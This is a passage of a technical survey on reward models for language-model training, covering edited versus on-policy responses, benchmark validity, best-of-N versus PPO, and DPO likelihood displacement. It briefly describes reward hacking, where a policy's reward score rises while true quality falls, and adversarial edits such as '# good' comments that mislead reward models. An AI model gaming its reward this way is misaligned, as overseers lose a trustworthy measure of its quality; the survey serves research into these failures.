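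Weighting can work when a dataset keeps a known share of the policy's unedited samples. In the test set with 85% accuracy, that share is one fifth, so no weight can exceed 5. If the policy would almost never write the edited text, the 800 edited pairs get weights near zero, the 200 natural pairs get weights near 5, and the weighted accuracy is the correct 65%. But deleting the edited pairs would give the same answer.

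### When editing does no harm

Editing does not bias a measurement if it leaves the average of *m* unchanged. For example, a reward model that is right on 65% of edited pairs and 65% of natural pairs will have 65% accuracy on any mixture of the two. Checking that the average is unchanged requires at least some of the policy's own outputs.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that ordinary unweighted training on text from the wrong source can be as good as any other method, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes that the correct label for a given text is the same wherever the text came from, that some setting of the model's parameters gives the true probabilities of the labels, and that some fairly mild technical conditions hold. The error still depends on how informative the source is about the features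 that matter for the policy's responses, but it shrinks to zero as the dataset grows.

This seems to conflict with the inconsistency result, but the two start from opposite assumptions about whether the reward model can represent human preferences exactly. Ackermann and colleagues assume it cannot, while Ge and colleagues assume it can and argue that very large models come close. If so, reward models that fit poorly where accuracy matters should become less of a problem as the models grow.

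When the edited response always wins, "prefer the better answer" and "prefer the edited answer" can fit the training data equally well. A larger model would not remove this shortcut, because it can represent both rules. The proof may not apply here, since it requires the data to determine a single best set of parameters. Editing is much safer when it appears about equally often, and in similar forms, among the chosen and rejected responses, and when the dataset also includes the kinds of mistakes the policy makes.

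## Are reward models as accurate on a model's own outputs as on edited ones?

Reward models are probably less accurate on a model's own outputs than on edited ones, at least when the task is to catch mistakes. The evidence is indirect, because few experiments compare a reward model's accuracy on edited and unedited text while keeping everything else the same. The closest comparison involves errors that models made on request, without any editing.

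### Natural and induced errors

While building the factual section of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tried three versions. In one, the rejected answers contained only natural errors. In another, they were all written under instructions to make mistakes, and the third mixed the two kinds. Reward models did worst on the version with only natural errors, which suggests that they are better at catching induced ones.

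Malik and colleagues do not give the scores for each version, so the difference could be small. Labelling errors may also account for some of it. GPT-4o and Claude decided which answers were accurate. When a model had been told to make a mistake, the instruction was further evidence that its answer contained one, but the labels for natural errors depend on the two judges alone. If the judges had mislabelled 10% of the natural items, a perfect reward model would have scored only 90% on them.

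It is also uncertain whether the result carries over to errors that an editor inserts. An inserted error might be easier to catch than one in a freshly written answer, because it clashes with the text around it. It might also be harder to catch, because the two answers are otherwise almost identical and give no other sign of which is worse.

Malik and colleagues also report correlations above 0.85 between reward models' scores on different versions of the section. These versions seem to differ in whether an item's four answers came from one model or from several. If so, the correlations don't show whether natural errors only lower every reward model's score or also change which one is best, and the reward model that is best at catching induced errors may not be the best at catching natural ones.

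Scores on the rest of the benchmark fit the main finding only loosely. All the wrong answers in the mathematics and instruction-following sections are natural. The top reward model in the results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, had its two lowest scores on these sections, 77.6% and 66.3%, and scored 98.4% on the section where the wrong answers were responses to altered prompts. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested as a judge, scored 89.8% on mathematics and only 80.5% on the altered prompts. The sections also differ in subject, and a model's skill at mathematics may affect its scores more than how the errors arose.

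### Giveaways in the test set

A reward model can also score well on a test because the right and wrong answers are formatted differently. *RewardBench* (2024), the predecessor of RewardBench 2, has a mathematics section that pairs reference solutions with wrong answers from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that every chosen solution put its final answer in a LaTeX box, while every rejected one put it under the heading "# Answer".

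They swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics. Accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%, so the format must have determined the result in at least 22% of the pairs. The accuracy of a reward model that scored only the format would have fallen from 100% to 0%, so the content still mattered a good deal.

The original pairs contain a clue because their text comes from two different sources. In best-of-N, all the candidates come from one policy and often share a format, so this clue is usually missing. A reward model's accuracy there could be well below 95%, even on equally difficult mathematics.

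Editing only one response in a pair can create a similar giveaway, like the added comments in the HelpSteer3 coding answers. But the format swap is also an edit, and it was useful because the researchers knew exactly what they had changed and could compare the result with the original. This let them measure how much the reward model relied on format.

### Changing the wording but not the answer

Wu and colleagues changed RewardBench's prompts and responses in 28 ways. Some changes added quotation marks, or spaces around punctuation. Others introduced typing errors, translated the text into Spanish and back five times, or had Llama 3 70B paraphrase it. Most changes affected both the chosen and rejected responses, so the better response should have stayed better.

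The team tested ten leading reward models, three of which were language models that chose between two responses instead of scoring each one. Accuracy fell substantially across models and types of change, in many cases below the 50% expected from guessing. The larger drops usually came from changes designed to mislead, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one.

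Paraphrasing is closer to ordinary editing, and its effect was smaller. The table shows results for a reward model the team trained in the standard way.

| RewardBench section | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on changed pairs | Drop from paraphrasing (points) | Drop from other changes (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 | 17.1 |
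| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 | 21.9 |

These changes made the test harder, whereas the induced errors in RewardBench 2 made it easier. The two results are compatible because a change that marks one response as the bad one gives the reward model an extra clue, while a change to both responses can remove clues it relied on or make the text unfamiliar.

Some of the drop may come from pairs whose labels no longer hold. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic changes such as paraphrasing do not always preserve meaning. A paraphrase might correct a small error in the rejected response, or introduce one into the chosen response. The original pairs do not come from a single policy, so neither accuracy column measures how well the reward model would do on a policy's own samples.

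The team then trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. The drop from paraphrasing shrank from 5.0 to 1.4 points in Chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 in Safety, but it barely changed in Chat Hard and grew slightly in Reasoning. The drop from other changes, which were not part of this training, shrank in all four sections.

The more robust reward model was 1.7 to 5.7 points less accurate on the original pairs. On the changed Safety pairs, too, the standard reward model was more accurate, at 75.3% against 73.1%. Despite its lower score on the original benchmark, the more robust model was no worse for improving a policy's outputs. When the researchers used both models for this, outputs improved with the more robust one won up to 59% of comparisons.

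Rewording can also raise a score. In *ExpertGenQA* (Shahgir, Lim and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote questions about US railway safety documents using three methods. GPT-4o then rephrased the questions in the style of human experts' questions, with instructions to keep the meaning. Two reward models scored each question as a response to the request "Please generate a question from the passage above." Rephrasing sharply raised the scores from both models, and the larger one, Nemotron-70B, scored the rephrased questions above the experts' own.

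The edited texts here were questions rather than answers, but the reward models scored them like any other response. The researchers also tested how useful the unrephrased questions were by training a search model on the set each method produced. The share of searches that put the right passage first ranged from 27.6% to 37.0% across methods, and the reward scores did not reflect these differences. The researchers did not repeat this test with the rephrased questions, so rephrasing may have made the questions more useful as well as raising their reward scores.

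The unedited text sometimes gets the higher score. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), which five commercial models used between 2.5 and 9.2 times as often as human writers did. The team classified 307 uses in the models' answers and found that 52.8% were correct but unnecessary, such as when an answer rejected an idea that nobody had suggested. These classifications are somewhat uncertain because two human annotators agreed on only 77 of 100 cases when sorting uses into necessary, unnecessary and defective.

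Peng and colleagues then edited the answers. One version reversed the phrase to "Y, not X", and another kept only Y. Five reward models scored the full answers. To separate style from quality, the researchers looked at pairs in which another model had given both versions the same score on every general measure of quality.

When the edit removed "not X", all five reward models scored the original higher more often than the edited version, in 52.7% to 69.2% of untied pairs. Each reward model scored only 59 or 71 pairs, and the 52.7% came from 29 wins to 26, which could easily be chance. Results were more mixed when the edit reversed the phrase. Three reward models scored the original higher in 73% to 78% of untied pairs, one was close to even, and one scored the reversed version higher in 64%.

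An editor who removes an unnecessary "not X" could therefore lower an answer's reward score without making the answer worse. Training a policy with one of these reward models might encourage the habit that the team's own editors were removing. The scores also depended very little on whether the context called for the phrase. When it did, the original's advantage over the shortened version was only about 0.015 standard deviations larger.

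The reward models may have been responding to something other than the phrase. Removing part of a sentence can leave the rest slightly awkward, and a quality score may not reflect this. The result would then show a general preference for unedited text. In either case, scores for the edited answers are a poor guide to how these reward models would score the policy's own answers.

### Reward models trained on expert edits

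Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on edited text, whereas the experiments above edited the text that reward models scored. The researchers had 1,282 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction by language models, each paired with a version that a trained writer had edited to improve it. Both versions had a quality score from 1 to 10. They trained on 1,000 of these pairs. Their best reward model learned both to choose the better of two paragraphs and to predict the score of a single one.

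In the pairs, the edited paragraph was always the better one, so the reward model could have learned to recognise editing instead of quality. A test with nine professional writers gives some evidence that it learned more than this. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 first drafts, and versions of the same models fine-tuned on the experts' edits wrote 20 revisions of each draft. The researchers discarded revisions that the reward model scored below the first draft. For each draft, three of the writers then ranked the draft, a random remaining revision and the revision with the highest reward score.

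The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the first draft. Both revisions were edited text, so the reward model could not have distinguished them just by detecting edits. The comparison may understate the reward model's usefulness, because the random revision had already beaten the draft on reward score.

The reward score was also more reliable when the two texts' scores were further apart. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. In best-of-N, the top few candidates often have similar scores, so choosing between them by score may be little better than guessing.

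Another test is harder to interpret. The researchers applied the experts' edits to a paragraph one at a time, and the median score rose by 0.2 with each edit, although the reward model had only seen paragraphs with all of the edits or none. The score would rise this way if every edit improved the writing a little, but also if the reward model simply measured how much editing a paragraph had received.

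The reward model's choices matched the writers' preferences less closely for Llama's drafts than for GPT-4o's. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest this is because the training data contained no text from Llama, which would be an off-policy gap. But the Llama drafts also had a different editor, the fine-tuned Llama model, whose revisions may have differed less in quality. The highest-scoring revision still had the best average rank for both models and for all three kinds of writing tested, including marketing, which was not in the training data.

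The team also compared several systems on five sets of writing, where guessing would score 50%. The systems included Skywork-8B-v0.2, a general-purpose reward model, and Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-written text.

| Test set | Texts in each pair | Reward model trained on edits | Skywork | Pangram |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LAMP-test | Model drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
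| LM Arena | Two unedited model responses | 51.0% | 55.8% | 48.4% |
| Synthetic Mirror | Published author and model | 99.8% | 90.3% | 100.0% |
| Art or Artifice | Published author and model, or two models | 80.6% | 68.1% | 72.6% |
| Style Mimic | Two human writers | 67.3% | 34.0% | 47.3% |

The first two rows are the most relevant. The reward model trained on edits was right on 72.6% of pairs that contained edited text but only 51.0% of pairs of unedited model responses, while Skywork scored about the same on both. The whole 22-point difference can't be attributed to editing, because experts labelled the edited pairs and members of the public labelled the others, and the two groups may want different things from writing. No system the team tested reached 60% on the unedited pairs. The result still shows that a reward model can learn experts' preferences about edited paragraphs without learning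 to predict how the public chooses between unedited outputs.

Pangram's results show how easily a test of writing quality can end up measuring authorship instead. Pangram detects AI writing, not writing quality, yet it averaged 65.0% over the five sets, more than Skywork's 60.5%. Its perfect score came from pairs where the human text was always the right answer. When both texts came from people, or both from models, it did no better than guessing. Detecting AI writing may also explain part of the 99.8% scored by the reward model trained on edits, but it cannot explain that model's 67.3% on pairs of human texts.

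Training on edited drafts also gave the reward model examples of how to improve weak paragraphs, but too few examples of excellent ones. The researchers therefore added 180 paragraphs of published human writing to the training data and assigned them high scores before using the reward model to compare language models with award-winning authors.

### Why matching the errors is not enough

An obvious way to make induced errors more useful is to copy the mistakes the model really makes. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They were teaching small language models to correct themselves, not training reward models, but they checked how closely the injected errors matched the natural ones, which few studies do.

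The models had to multiply four-digit numbers and solve small Sudoku puzzles, writing out each step. The researchers took correct solutions and replaced some steps with wrong ones. After each wrong step, they added the words "AH! I MADE A MISTAKE" and then the correct step. One fifth of the training examples contained one to four such errors at random places. The models learned to produce the announcement and the correction, but training did not reward them for producing the error.

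To choose realistic errors for multiplication, the team looked at the mistakes models made after training only on correct solutions. They defined several types of error to inject, such as changing a digit or getting a carry wrong, and adjusted the frequency of each type to raise the final accuracy of a separate model, Gemma 2. They then collected 100 natural errors from each of three models and, for each error, generated 10,000 injected errors at the same point in the solution. The injected errors included an exact copy of the natural one in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for Gemma 3 and 96.0% for Llama 3.2.

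Despite this close match, the training brought little improvement. Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than five points. On Sudoku it rose by about ten points for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma. The models had learned to catch injected errors but were much worse at catching natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma recognised 83% of injected errors but only 20% of natural ones. On Sudoku, Qwen recognised 94% of injected errors but only 8% of natural ones.

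Qwen did better on multiplication, where it recognised 100% of injected errors and 78% of natural ones. However, it corrected 99% of the injected errors but only 40% of the natural ones. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the same wrong step.

The researchers checked how well injected errors matched natural ones only for multiplication, so the Sudoku results might reflect kinds of mistakes that they did not inject. That explanation does not work for the multiplication results, because nearly every natural error there could also have been injected.

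The likely explanation is that the injected errors matched the model's own errors but occurred in different situations. The researchers injected errors at random places, including steps the model would have found easy, whereas a model's own errors tend to come at steps it finds hard. The model can notice an error at an easy step because it would have written something else, but at a hard step it may miss the error because it would have written the same wrong answer.

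An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 90% of steps are easy for a model and 10% are hard, and all of its own errors occur at the hard ones. It recognises every error at an easy step but only 20% of those at a hard step. With errors injected at random, its recognition rate is

$$0.9\times100\% + 0.1\times20\% = 92\%$$

but on its own errors the rate is 20%. The same wrong digits could appear in both sets. In training, nine out of ten injected errors would teach the model to catch mistakes that it does not make.

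Covering the natural errors helps in one respect, by making importance weighting possible. In the example, weighting errors at hard steps by 10 and errors at easy steps by zero would give the correct figure of 20%. But someone would first have to sample the model's own solutions and check them to find out which steps are hard for it.

The experiment is limited evidence about reward models. The "natural" errors came from a version of each model trained only on correct solutions, so they were not strictly on-policy for the version being tested, although the two versions shared a starting point. All the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A reward model judges text written by another model, the policy, and may do well where the policy struggles. The problem is most likely to affect a reward model that shares the policy's weaknesses, as it might if developers built both from the same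 base model.

The researchers also tried asking language models to write more realistic errors. In these early attempts, the models often admitted that they were making a mistake, or made one that looked implausible. If the answers written on request for RewardBench 2 contained similar but fainter signs, that would help explain why they were easier for reward models to reject than answers with natural errors.

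## Does a reward model's benchmark score predict how well it trains a policy?

A reward model's benchmark score predicts well how it will do in best-of-N sampling, but predicts poorly how well it will train a policy with PPO. The evidence bears only indirectly on edited text, because the reward models differ in their base model or in whose responses they learned from, and none of the experiments varies editing alone.

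### The same reward models in two uses

Malik and colleagues tested both uses with RewardBench 2. For best-of-N, they drew 16 responses to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model that had not yet had preference training. The prompts came from seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming and following instructions. For each of 113 reward models, the team graded the response it scored highest on each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average result was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

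The figure might be lower for a better policy. The team also tried generating the responses with stronger models, but so many of their 16 answers were correct that the choice among them showed little about the reward model.

The team trained the same Tulu model with PPO in 17 runs, each using a different reward model. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A version trained with DPO on similar preference data averaged 60.3. The table groups the 17 runs. Its best-of-N and PPO columns use different tasks, so numbers can be compared only within a column.

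| Reward model's base | Preference data | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | After PPO |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tulu | Tulu, with or without Skywork | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu | Tulu, with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu | Skywork only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu, with or without Skywork | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

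The policy trained with the highest-scoring reward model on the benchmark (72.9) reached only 54.5, barely above its starting point, while the policy trained with a reward model that scored 49.8 reached 60.2. The benchmark did identify the very bad reward models, but among the nine in the first row, benchmark scores varied by 19 points while policy scores after PPO varied by only 1.2.

In runs with the same preference data and training settings, policies trained with two Tulu-based reward models scored 59.5 and 60.3, while one trained with a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 56.4. The gap is surprising because both bases were developed from the same Llama model. It remained when the team weakened PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Other benchmarks had the same problem. The original RewardBench, for example, also scored the three Llama-based reward models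 above all the others.

Malik and colleagues call these reward models "off-policy" because their base models come from a different lineage than the policy. They put reward models whose training prompts differ from the PPO prompts in the same group. The term does not mean that something other than the policy wrote the text. During PPO, all 17 reward models scored fresh samples from the policy.

The experiment did not include a comparison that changed only who wrote the rated responses. The Skywork-only runs come closest, because the Tulu data includes some of the starting policy's responses and the Skywork data comes from other collections, but the prompts also differed between the two datasets. The results are a reason to doubt that a reward model that scores well on edited text will do as well in PPO, but they do not measure how much of that performance is lost.

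### Why best-of-N and PPO disagree

The Llama-based reward models judged the policy's samples well. In the best-of-N test, they chose among responses from the model that PPO started with, and they got the three best results of the 17. The trouble in PPO therefore probably came from how PPO uses the scores, or from how the policy changed during training.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every response correctly always picks the best one. PPO is a *policy gradient* method, and these methods also depend on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy has three equally likely responses. One reward model scores them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and another scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both pick the same response in best-of-N. But policy gradient training favours a response in proportion to how far its score is above the average, which is 0.3 for the first reward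 model's top response and 0.01 for the second's. The second reward model therefore pushes the policy in the same direction, but only a thirtieth as strongly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this spread with the *reward variance*, the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's average score for that prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big]$$

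They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long, however accurate the reward model is. Multiplying every score by a constant may not help much, because the reward model may separate responses well in general but not the ones the policy being trained tends to write. The same reward model can therefore suit one policy and not another.

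Their main experiment did vary the source of the training responses, though it used other models' text rather than edits. They trained five reward models for a policy based on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. The training pairs came from the policy for some prompts and from UltraFeedback, a collection of other models' responses, for the rest. A larger reward model labelled all the pairs as a stand-in for human preferences.

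| Prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

A benchmark made of UltraFeedback responses would rank the reward model in the last row highest, though it was the least accurate on the policy's own text and had the lowest variance. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this one trained the policy poorly and tended to cause *reward hacking*, in which the score keeps rising while the true quality falls. However, replacing a quarter of the policy's pairs with off-policy data lowered accuracy on the policy's responses by only 0.4 points and raised it on the others by 10.2 points.

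The team also trained the policy with a version of the labelling model that ranked responses identically but gave them more similar scores. This sixth reward model was perfectly accurate, yet it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones did. Across all six, true improvement after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The negative correlations are due in large part to the perfectly accurate reward model with low variance, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can differ in other sets of reward models. Accuracy matters more in longer training, where a flawed reward model's benefits level off sooner and can reverse.

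Low variance might explain what happened to the Llama-based reward models, but the best-of-N results cannot confirm or rule this out because they depend only on the order of the scores.

Another possible explanation is that PPO can change the policy much more than best-of-N can. With 16 samples, best-of-N makes any response at most 16 times as likely as before, because it can only choose from those samples. If a reward model badly overrates a response that the policy writes once in a million tries, best-of-N will return it at most 16 times in a million. PPO can make the same response more likely with each update until it is common.

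*R-Align* (2026) describes two training runs whose reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had similar scores on three preference benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. Both reward models are language models that write out their reasoning before judging. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the average score on general, science, programming and instruction-following tests kept improving only for the policy trained with Qwen3-14B. It collapsed for the policy trained with RRM-32B.

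The way a benchmark selects its test cases can also make its scores misleading. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on problems whose answers are equations, matrices and similar objects, using an automatic checker to decide which answers to reward. In an earlier test on 168 human-labeled answers, a language model trained for checking had been right on 82.7%, and a rule-based program on only 6.0%. Yet the small model's average test score, 13.3 before training, fell to 9.5 when the language model was the checker and rose to 16.3 when the rule-based program was.

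The rule-based program was right on only 6.0% of the 168 answers because the team had selected cases where it disagreed with o3, a strong OpenAI model that was usually right. That score therefore doesn't estimate how often the program would be right in training. An editor who fills a test set with one kind of mistake can distort a reward model's score in the same way. But GPT-OSS-120B, which had the highest score on this test at 95.2%, also gave by far the best training result, 31.8.

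### When a wrong score does no harm

A reward model that makes more mistakes on the policy's samples does not always train a worse policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors have almost no effect on policy gradient training and that others speed it up. In the simplest case they analyse, each response *y* to a prompt has its own adjustable number *z(y)*, and raising it makes the response more likely. Training changes it at the rate

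$$\frac{dz(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big[r(y)-V\big]$$

where *V* is the policy's current average reward. The factor π(y) means that a wrong score for a response the policy almost never writes hardly matters. Many edited responses are of this kind. A reward model could misjudge them and still train the policy well, and judging them correctly would do little to help.

This holds only if the errors are limited to those rare responses. A reward model that learned a bad rule from edited text, such as "longer is better", will apply it to common responses too.

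An error is also usually harmless if the wrong score is below the policy's average, because training still makes the response less likely. The error is harmful if the response is actually the best one.

A reward model's errors can even help the policy learn faster. Suppose the policy writes an excellent response 0.1% of the time, a mediocre one 10% of the time and various bad ones otherwise, and the true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.818. The formula gives the mediocre response a push of 0.1 × 1.618, or about 0.16, and the excellent one a push of 0.001 × 1.818, or about 0.002. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre response and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 as well, only the excellent response gets a positive push. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily large amount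 of time when the excellent response is rare enough.

Scoring a bad response too high is harmful even when the error looks small. If a reward model gives a common bad response a mediocre score instead of a low one, the policy can get stuck on that response, even though the reward model still ranks the best response first.

The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt, but the team found a similar effect in a real language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting with a verb and meeting another condition. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, giving half the reward for following either one could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that followed both could teach it both. This did not always happen, and sometimes partial credit worked where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

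Shang and colleagues used these ideas to design a new accuracy measure, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse responses score below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the measures with the true improvement. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Results were similar when they calculated accuracy on RewardBench 2.

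Shang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to test responses that the policy was likely to write, but this did not consistently help. This could mean, as they interpret it, that off-policy text is not the main reason accuracy predicts so poorly. However, their weights depended on the average probability per token instead of the probability of the whole response. If two 100-token responses have average token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the policy is about 10³⁰ times as likely to write the first, but the first gets only twice the weight. The test therefore corrected only slightly for off-policy text.

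A benchmark closer to the intended use may predict results better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate significantly more strongly with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

### Changing the preference dataset

A reward model's accuracy can also fall on a new test set when both the old and new sets contain ordinary preference pairs. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim, either helpfulness or harmlessness.

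One reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on the unedited HelpSteer3 pairs, was right on 79.3% of new pairs from that dataset but only 61.0% of pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The same base model reached 72.6% on Anthropic's data when it was trained on that data, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop. Across all the datasets, training on a different dataset from the one used for testing lowered accuracy by an average of 5.2 points, even with the datasets' own labels.

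The loss cannot be attributed to authorship alone, because the prompts, the responses and the way people or models labelled them all changed too. For example, the preferred responses averaged 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's data. Still, moving a reward model from edited pairs to a policy's own samples may also change several of these things at once.

Le and colleagues also used some of their reward models to choose the best of four responses. Of the three training methods they compared, the one that led to the highest accuracy on pairs also led to the best choices, which agrees with the RewardBench 2 result for best-of-N.

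### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

Developers have long known that a reward model can go out of date. When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, it collected human preferences weekly on responses from its latest chat models, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the policy starts producing kinds of responses it was not trained on.

Collecting new labels is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to keep reward models up to date, such as reweighting old pairs, which Ackermann and colleagues tested. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a language model to judge the policy's own responses on problems with known answers, then used its judgments to train the policy. This worked better than using a judge trained on other models' responses or a larger judge without this training.

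*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) updates the reward model during policy training without new labels. For each prompt, its method, SAVE, samples several responses from the current policy and compares each one's score with a learned estimate of the average score for that prompt. It leaves out responses close to that estimate, then trains the reward model to score those above it higher and those below it lower. The risk is that the reward model learns from its own judgments, so if it already overrates a certain kind of response, there is no outside label to correct it.

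Benchmark gains were small. The original reward model averaged 76.0% over six benchmarks, and more training on fixed preference data brought it to 76.4%. SAVE reached 76.7% with responses from Qwen2.5-3B and 77.3% with responses from Qwen3-4B. Updating the reward model on the Qwen3-4B policy's samples without also training the policy gave 76.5%. Much of the extra gain therefore seems to depend on the policy changing. A simpler method, which treated the highest- and lowest-scoring samples as a preference pair, barely improved on the original.

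The updates were meant to make the reward model more accurate on the policy's own samples. These benchmarks do not measure that improvement, because they mostly contain other models' text, and one of them, RM-Bench, includes many edited responses.

Qwen3-4B scored higher when the reward model was updated during training than when it was trained with GRPO, a policy gradient method, using the original reward model throughout. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length, was 53.3% with updates and 51.7% without. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, its win rate was 33.5% with updates and 30.2% without. The policy had scored 31.9% on Arena-Hard before any of this training, so training with the fixed reward model had made it worse on that benchmark.

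For Qwen2.5-3B, the adjusted win rate rose from 16.3% to 17.9%, but the unadjusted one fell from 24.4% to 21.6%. Wang and colleagues then used the finished reward model to train a new copy of the policy from the start. This raised the adjusted win rate to 20.2% and the unadjusted one to 27.7%, even though the reward model's benchmark average was only 0.7 points higher than before the updates.

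## What happens when a policy is trained on edited responses?

When trained on edited responses with DPO, some policies improve a great deal, some barely change and some get worse. The outcome depends on how much better the edits are than the policy's own answers, how unlikely the edits are under the policy, and which version of the training loss developers use.

### How DPO treats an edited response

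For a prompt *x* with chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

At the start of training, the policy matches the reference model, so both terms inside the brackets are zero. Every pair therefore begins with a loss of about 0.69, even if the policy assigns one response a much higher probability than the other. As the gap between the terms grows, the loss falls and the pair has less influence on the policy.

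Suppose a policy writes a 100-token answer with a log-probability of −60, and an editor turns it into one with a log-probability of −200. Training with β set to 0.1 raises the edit's log-probability by 30, to −170, and leaves the original's unchanged. Multiplying that increase by β gives a margin of 3, so the loss is only 0.05 and the pair has about a tenth of its initial influence. But the original is still about 10⁴⁸ times as likely as the edit under the policy.

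For this reason, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO learns very little from an unlikely revised response. They also make the stronger claim that a policy can never learn a response whose probability under the reference model is close to zero. DPO's underlying objective penalises KL divergence from the reference model, and the divergence becomes infinite as that probability approaches zero. But for a real language model the penalty is finite. In the example, raising the edit's probability to 1% would add only about 2 to the KL divergence. A policy can also learn something general from an edit, such as giving more precise dates, without becoming likely to reproduce it.

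Training on a very light edit can also make the editor's wording less likely. If the original and the edit start with the same 50 words, those words have the same probability in both responses and cancel out of the loss. The training signal then comes only from the changed word and what follows it. Suppose the policy initially gives the original word a probability of 60%, the editor's word 5% and all other words 35%. Training could change these figures to 15%, 10% and 75%, or to 6%, 4% and 90%. Both outcomes make the editor's word eight times as likely relative to the original one, so they reduce the loss equally. But in the second outcome, the editor's word is less likely than before training, and the policy usually writes neither word.

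### When the chosen response becomes less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses during training, even as the loss falls. This is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, but it can also move to much worse ones.

The first demonstration used one-word answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt reduced the probability of "No" from 85% to as low as 1%, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" likewise made "No" and "Never" more likely.

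Their explanation starts from the vectors a model uses to represent tokens. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with another vector that represents the text so far. DPO moves this second vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. As an invented example, let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, 1) and "Yes" (−2, 1), where the first number represents how negative the word is. "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 0). A small step in that direction changes the scores in proportion to −2 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. Subtracting two similar vectors removes most of what they share, which here includes the negative meaning of both words.

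For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal vectors at every position. If H(y) is this sum for response *y*, their similarity score is

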